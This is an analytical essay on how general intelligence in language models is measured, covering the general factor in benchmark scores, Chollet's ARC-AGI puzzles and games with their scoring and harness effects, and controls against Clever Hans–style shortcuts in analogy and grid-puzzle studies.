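A profile of separate abilities is most useful if a system can be strong in one and weak in another. But in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers have since found the same pattern in the scores of LLMs, and some of them think general intelligence in machines should be defined by this pattern.

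### The general factor in people

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

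To extract a general factor, researchers put all the scores on the same scale and look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the component accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If each pair of 12 tests has a correlation of 0.45, the first principal component accounts for 50% of the variance in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it accounts for 8%. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation specific to each test and would give 45% for the correlated tests. In human samples, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

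Even people who deny that general intelligence exists can accept these figures, because the calculation does not show why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later identified it with processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. Both treated *g* as a real cause of good scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence that supporters cite. *g* predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and the general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

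Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916, now known as sampling theory. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the correlation found in humans, even though the model includes no general process. The theory can also explain why total scores on different sets of tests correlate so strongly. If two sets each contained 20 such tests, their totals would correlate at about 0.95, because both sets would draw on all the processes to a similar extent.

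Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well comes across more new words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. On both Thomson's account and this one, *g* is like a stock market index, which summarises many share prices but does not cause them to rise. A good summary can still predict job performance, so *g*'s predictive success does not show that *g* is a cause.

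### General factors in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did an early analysis of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they found three factors instead of one: comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. The factors fitted the data rather poorly because there were so few models for so many tasks.

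Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed those that seemed to be near-copies of others, and analysed the remaining 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) later found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

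Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among all of these models than among people, but this doesn't mean that the models are more intelligent. Gignac and a co-author had earlier proposed that AGI should refer to positive correlations among AI systems' scores, not to a human level of ability. By this definition, very weak systems can have AGI. Half of the 591 models in the sample got less than 9% of the questions right on a test of school arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability", partly because none of their tests covered spatial skills and partly because the models might be showing acquired knowledge instead of intelligence.

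They also suggest some mundane reasons for the high correlations. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those in a full human intelligence test.

The choice of tests can considerably change the strength of the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver works out which pattern completes a grid. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish much, but a set of tests with more puzzles like these might well have produced a weaker general factor.

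### A general factor without a shared ability

Suppose an AI company has five teams, one each for law, chemistry, translation, chess and programming. No team's work helps any other team, but each makes steady progress, so every new model tends to be better than the last in all five subjects.

A model's score on each test is then the sum of a trend, which depends only on its release date, and an independent part, which differs from test to test. If the trend has a variance of 9 and the independent part a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92% of the variance. This is a very strong general factor, even though the five abilities have nothing in common except their dependence on release date.

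Suppose researchers look only at models from a period one third as long. The spread due to the trend also falls to a third, so its variance falls from 9 to 1. The correlations drop to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the first component's share of the variance drops to 60%. The general factor is much weaker, even though the company is making its models exactly as before.

Test scores can correlate without depending on a common ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, for example, vocabulary correlates strongly with jumping distance, because older children do better at both. Intelligence tests therefore compare people with others of the same age. Models have no equivalent of a normal adult population. Developers build each one to improve on earlier models, often with particular benchmarks in mind, and may release only those that did well in internal tests. They also train different models on much of the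 same text. Better text about both law and chemistry could raise a model's scores in both, even if the two subjects drew on no common ability.

Strong correlations are therefore likely whether or not the models share a general ability, so they are only weak evidence for one, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

### Removing the trend

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor was due to release dates. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores. When he subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell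 only to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive.

This is good evidence that release dates are not the whole explanation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives a less certain result for a set of benchmarks that includes tests of economically useful work. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance (the variance that all the factors explain together) from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change ran from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so the true effect could be large or zero.

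Krakauer's title refers to his comparison of four periods, for which he used four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest when all developers were simply building larger models, and that it weakened as they began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering. But the last period includes only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variance by chance, so we can learn almost nothing from a share of 64%. He acknowledges that he could not test this period statistically.

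The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, compares a figure from eight models with one from seven. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the fall because each period lasted only a few months, but the second period lasted 13 months and the third lasted six. He estimates that scores on competition mathematics were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so the trend could have raised the correlations much more in the longer period, as in the example of the five teams. Models were also approaching full marks on some benchmarks, which left fewer real differences to detect. Developers may have specialised, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

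Krakauer also concludes that, beneath the general factor, a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. If the remaining variation is equal across the five, the average correlation has to be −1/4, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

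### Whether the factor is just size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor in language models' test scores largely reflects model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change hands. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models in that factor.

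To have construct validity, a test of mathematical ability should correlate more with other mathematics tests than with history tests. If all the tests correlate with one another, the scores may reflect model size or some general skill at benchmarks, and researchers have little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability. The lowest correlation Ilić and Gignac found, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, one of which they had classified as reasoning and the other as mathematical knowledge. Scores on European history and health correlated at 0.94.

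Kearns proposed a model that lets size influence several distinct abilities and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top of the scale and faster in between. Under this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version that used the S-shaped curve but ignored size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the curve, not because the model took size into account. This means the result doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

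In a simpler check, controlling for size lowered the average correlation between the tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. This also suggests that size doesn't explain everything. If larger networks learn skills that help with every task, then size is one of the causes of general ability rather than an alternative to it, and controlling for size removes part of what researchers are trying to measure. Controlling for release date could do the same, since later models may be better at everything because developers have improved something that all the tasks require.

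Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities better than correlations can. For example, researchers could train a model further on chemistry alone and see whether it also improves at law.

### What the factor says about one model

Whatever its cause, the general factor is useful for prediction. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that, for 83% of pairs of recent AI systems, scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted which system would do better on a given benchmark. Someone choosing between two models for an untested task can therefore learn a lot from existing scores. But those scores leave out some of what matters, since adding a language model's estimate to a prediction based on two general factors cut the squared error by 42%.

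Being able to predict which model will do better doesn't tell us whether either one is generally intelligent. If every model's mathematics score dropped by 40 points, all the models would be terrible at mathematics, but the correlations and the general factor would stay the same. Conversely, if a hundred models could all do everything an educated adult can do, and all got the same scores, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no general factor.

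Factor analysis also misses an ability that every model lacks, just as it misses one that all people share. A group of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if none of them could remember what happened yesterday.

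## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

A test of whether models are good at learning has to give them something new to learn. The AI researcher François Chollet has designed such tests since 2019, based on a definition of intelligence that is entirely about learning.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

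skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system does in the end. Priors are the relevant information it had before it started, and experience is the relevant new information it got from practice. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. This difficulty is 0 if the test only repeats the practice.

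Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, starting with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8, while the second, needing experience of 0.9, scores 0.4. Chollet also allows for the chance that learning fails, weights each task by its value, and averages over all the tasks in the scope.

Nobody can calculate the result of Chollet's formula exactly, because the formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. Unlike them, Chollet doesn't want a universal scale. He thinks any measure of intelligence depends on a choice of tasks, and that we can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to people. He therefore wants to compare machines with humans.

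The formula explains why Chollet considers skill alone to be weak evidence of intelligence. A developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. In the extreme case, a program could store a vast number of positions from a video game with a good move for each, and always play the move stored with the position most like the current one. With unlimited data it could master that game, but it would be useless at a different game. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

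Although language models have read far more than any person, the formula barely penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. A model that solves a puzzle about coloured squares loses almost no credit for also knowing cookery, but it loses a great deal if it has practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. This seems right, and Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and that he chose his to be useful for research.

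### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle and rebounds.

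Chollet wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so the puzzles avoid words, arrows and pictures of real things. They assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which infants seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes knowing that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have insides and outsides. Chollet concedes that nobody knows exactly what people are born with, or whether his puzzles capture it correctly. The puzzles also aren't presented in quite the same way to both, since people see colours while a language model usually reads rows of numbers.

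He suggested in 2019 that if a machine solved the puzzles as well as people do, it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts.

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Progress was slow until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, did much better. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles have the same format but take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The ARC-AGI-2 web page gives the average human score as 60%, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, although it is unclear which puzzles this refers to. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra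 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

These high scores are less impressive than they would have been in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, there are few kinds of puzzle the model hasn't practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

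A small specialised program can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. The one Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of computing per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The public can play 25 of them, and the other 110 are private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, so reflexes don't matter. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

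The player gets no rules and no description of the goal. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain only how to reply. The player has to find out what the keys do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

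The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. They rejected any level, other than introductory ones, that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. Such a program would suggest that the games were too similar. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

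### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 participants, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they beat. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game beat every level. The figure is 100% because the foundation dropped or revised games that failed this test. It does not mean that any one person could beat all 135 games. Participants managed about nine in a session, so nobody came close to trying them all.

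The published results for the public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat the one labelled bp35. Four more cleared eight of its nine levels.

Two wins out of ten is also a lenient test for a game. A game that only one person in five can beat still has a 62% chance of passing. The private games, which produce the official scores, are harder than the public ones, so the share of people who can beat a typical private game may well be below 42%.

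### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If a model finishes a level, ARC Prize's documentation divides the human number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. Where a person needs 10 actions:

| The model's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |

A model that needs 100 actions therefore scores almost nothing even though it has solved the level. It might be stopped before then, because *ARC-AGI-3* says that official tests limit models to five times the human number of actions to save money. A model that finished every level just within the limit would score 4%.

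Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%. A model can earn up to 115% on a level for beating the human number, which can make up for being slightly slow on another level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.

Until April 2026, ARC Prize took the human baseline for each level from the second-best player. This made luck too important, since in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the lowest number of actions. ARC Prize switched to the median player on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

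This median includes only people who finished the level, and when their number is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. When only two or three people finished a level, the median player is also the second-best, so the change made no difference. The standard on those levels is still a person who did much better than most.

A pseudonymous critic, momom2, calls the contrast between people's 100% and the models' scores of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The two figures do measure different things. People's 100% means that at least two people beat each game, while a model's score measures how efficiently it played on average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games when scored the way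 the models were. A low human figure suits OpenAI, but an average near 48% is plausible because most human attempts failed.

The critic goes too far, though. The gap between 48% and less than 1% is still enormous, and slow play cannot explain it. A model that finished every level within the limit would have scored at least about 4%, but the models in March failed to finish most levels.

### The scores of 2026

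At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. A much simpler system had already scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a 2025 competition that used an early version of the test. It was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried as many actions as it could to find a winning sequence. Nobody would call that system more generally intelligent than Opus 4.6, so a higher score does not always indicate more general ability.

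Scores then rose very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, one for each harness.

The standard harness keeps whatever the model writes in its visible replies but deletes the private reasoning behind each move. The version that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most the last 42 screens. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts.

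| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard harness come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable's 97.7% is listed on ARC Prize's results page and was presumably achieved with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed that harness to reach 100%.

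On the standard harness, Astra's progress was a rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is very large. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% changes both the model and the harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to such comparisons. Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the other, so the harness accounts for about 36 points.

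OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarised the older material. The model also wrote a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before every move.

### Which harness allows a fairer comparison with people

On each turn, a model using the standard harness sees its recent moves and a note from its previous turn, but not its earlier reasoning. People in the human study remembered their theories about the game and why they had tried each move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they played.

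The match is imperfect because a text summary may preserve the details of earlier levels better than human memory does, and the participants had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own programs. In the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The participants had no such tools, so this comparison favours the machine.

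ARC Prize still has good reasons to report results from the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes the models easier to compare. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes. That may be true, but the requirement is demanding, since many people would play badly if they forgot their thoughts after each move.

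The foundation had a further reason in March to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one around three public games, and the foundation tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' strategies and don't transfer. This criticism is fair for a harness tailored to particular games, but not for keeping a model's reasoning, which gives the model no hints about any game and which OpenAI already did in its ordinary products.

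With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could beat the games. It now says leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

However, the score doesn't count how much thinking a system does. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The difference in cost matters to anyone paying for the work, but it matters less under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is about how much information a system needs in order to learn.

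The score also leaves out a large part of Chollet's formula, the relevant knowledge a player has before the game. The number of actions estimates only the player's experience within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games could need very few actions and still have learned inefficiently overall. Keeping the games private does not prevent this, since a developer can make others like them. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for its test, but outsiders can't inspect how companies train their models.

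Specialised preparation helps. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the foundation's annual competition that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, running offline on one graphics card for nine hours. It used a freely available language model with a harness that prompted it to test theories about the rules and save the confirmed ones in files. The system did not train on the test games, but Frieder attributes its success to many choices made for this competition. Enough preparation for the test can therefore produce a score of about 75% without a leading company's best model.

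### Whether failure shows more than success

ARC Prize has treated its test as able to rule out AGI but not to confirm it. When the foundation published its human data in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra nearly got full marks, it called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call it AGI.

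The foundation had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed the rules since. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine does not meet this definition if there is even one skill that people can learn and it can't, but success at one kind of game doesn't show that it can learn every other skill. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly objects that nobody yet knows how robust Astra's ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks.

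It is therefore reasonable to treat failure as stronger evidence than success, but if failure makes general intelligence less likely, success has to make it more likely. Suppose that 95% of generally intelligent systems would match people on the games, and that 40% of other systems would too, because their developers had trained them on similar games. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 5/60, or 1/12, and success has a ratio of 95/40, or about 2.4. Someone who starts with a 20% belief that a system is generally intelligent should drop to 2% if it fails and rise to 37% if it succeeds. With these numbers, anyone who thought the scores in March were strong evidence against AGI should also have treated the scores in September as evidence for it, though much weaker.

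A harness that discards the player's reasoning makes failure weaker evidence. If 30% of generally intelligent systems and 80% of other systems failed with such a harness, the ratio for failure would be three to eight, and a failure would lower the same person's estimate only from 20% to 9%. The foundation's "receipt" was therefore less conclusive than it sounded, but the foundation was probably still right about the March models. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning only tripled its score on the public games, leaving it below the average tester, and the March models had started from much lower scores.

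The foundation also chooses what to test with machines' weaknesses in mind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tests are good for finding out whether any gap between humans and machines remains, but they exaggerate its typical size, much as an exam made up only of questions a pupil got wrong last year would underrate that pupil. If designers kept looking for tasks like these and could no longer find any, that would be better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score on any one version.

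ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Most adults have never invented anything important or improved an AI system. Unless the new tests are as easy for ordinary people as the games were meant to be, a machine could fail them and still be as generally intelligent as an ordinary adult.

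## Right answers reached in unintended ways

A score on a puzzle or game shows that a player succeeded, but not how. If the player's method works only under test conditions, the success is weak evidence of what the player can do elsewhere. Psychologists who study animals and infants have dealt with this problem for more than a century. Their standard example is a horse called Clever Hans.

Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could also answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, neither of which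 should matter to a horse that can add. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching for tiny changes in people's expressions that showed him when to stop tapping. The questioners made these signals unintentionally, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

According to *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, researchers have since built special apparatus to keep animals from picking up such cues. But Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies still got through peer review without proper controls.

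Infants can't explain their choices either. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden circle with googly eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the two shapes, nearly all the babies reached for the triangle. The researchers ran controls to check, for instance, that the babies did not simply like upward movement, and concluded that infants as young as six months prefer individuals who help others.

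In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf pointed out that the circle bounced when it reached the top, but never in the other scene. They repeated the show with the bouncing in different places. The babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bouncing, and split evenly when both scenes had it. Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's version had kept the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to get up the hill. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the original study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories tested many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

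Hans really did tap the right number, and researchers only had to explain why. With the babies, researchers spent years arguing over the reason for a preference that the largest experiment then failed to find. That experiment doesn't quite settle whether infants have such a preference, because *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports one in a different scene, measured by where the infants looked instead of what they reached for.

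Melanie Mitchell tells both stories in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, and offers six principles for testing machines. Researchers should watch for their tendency to see human traits in other things, since what looks like a happy smile on a monkey is a sign of terror. They should doubt their favourite explanation and design controls for the alternatives, as Pfungst did. They should try new variations of the test items and investigate how a system gets its answers. They should consider whether something irrelevant to an ability kept the system from showing it. They should also publish negative results and study the system's errors. For example, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer, which reflects its training in predicting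 text.

Mitchell thinks that controls for alternative explanations are perhaps the most important of these, and that people who test AI mostly neglect them. She would like more exchanges like the one about the babies, in which each group tried to break the previous group's explanation. She took part in one such exchange about analogies.

### Analogies in altered alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better on average, and the types of problem that were hard for people tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. It also outscored 40 undergraduates on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with the last cell left empty to fill in. Webb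 and colleagues had invented the matrices, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. The researchers concluded that such models had acquired an ability to solve a broad range of new analogy problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet used in analogy problems, swapping the places of up to 20 letters in some and replacing the letters with a made-up sequence of symbols in others. The solver could see the new alphabet, so the reasoning required was the same. On the simplest problems, people were right 75% of the time and did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged between 35% and 49%, and did much worse with the altered alphabets. People's advantage was smaller on harder problems, such as those in which the second string ran backwards. With one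 such complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%.

Lewis and Mitchell also moved the empty cell in the digit matrices to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could easily locate the empty cell. A model trained to continue text may be better at filling a gap at the end than one in the middle.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed the failures with altered alphabets to difficulty with counting. In some of their problems the relevant letters were two places apart, and GPT-4 could seldom tell how far apart two letters were in an altered alphabet. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote programs to look up each letter's position, and it solved the problems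 about as well as people did. When they told it not to use code, it got only 22.5% right. In 38% of its mistakes with code, it had followed a less abstract rule that also fitted the example, as people had in 39% of theirs.

Lewis and Mitchell had already answered an earlier version of this argument by denying that the solver needs to count. In one of their examples, a shuffled alphabet includes the stretches b f z t n and p d i c s, and b f z t changes to b f z n. To change p d i c to p d i s in the same way, the solver only has to notice that n comes right after t, and then find the letter right after c. GPT-4 named the next letter in their altered alphabets correctly every time they asked. Difficulty with counting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may well explain failures on problems where the letters are two places apart, but it does not explain the trouble with the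 moved gap.

All these models are long out of date. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the problems from Webb's reply. GPT-5.4 got 99% right when the letters were one place apart and 97% when they were two places apart. People in Webb's study averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. A good model now easily beats people at a task that was once used as evidence against analogical reasoning in language models. But GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored only 59% and 29.5% on the two kinds of problem.

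Long and colleagues used only one altered alphabet, which researchers had published in 2023 along with problems based on it, so GPT-5.4 may have seen it in training. That probably doesn't explain its whole score, since the other models may have seen the same pages and did much worse. But a new alphabet would have been a better test and very easy to make.

### The rules behind correct grids

A more direct way to learn how a system solved a problem is to ask it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest.

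The researchers, who include Mitchell, asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. The models received each grid as rows of digits standing for colours, and could run code. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

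| | Correct grids | Share of these with the intended rule | Puzzles solved with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 44% |
| People | 73% | 74–91% | 54–67% |

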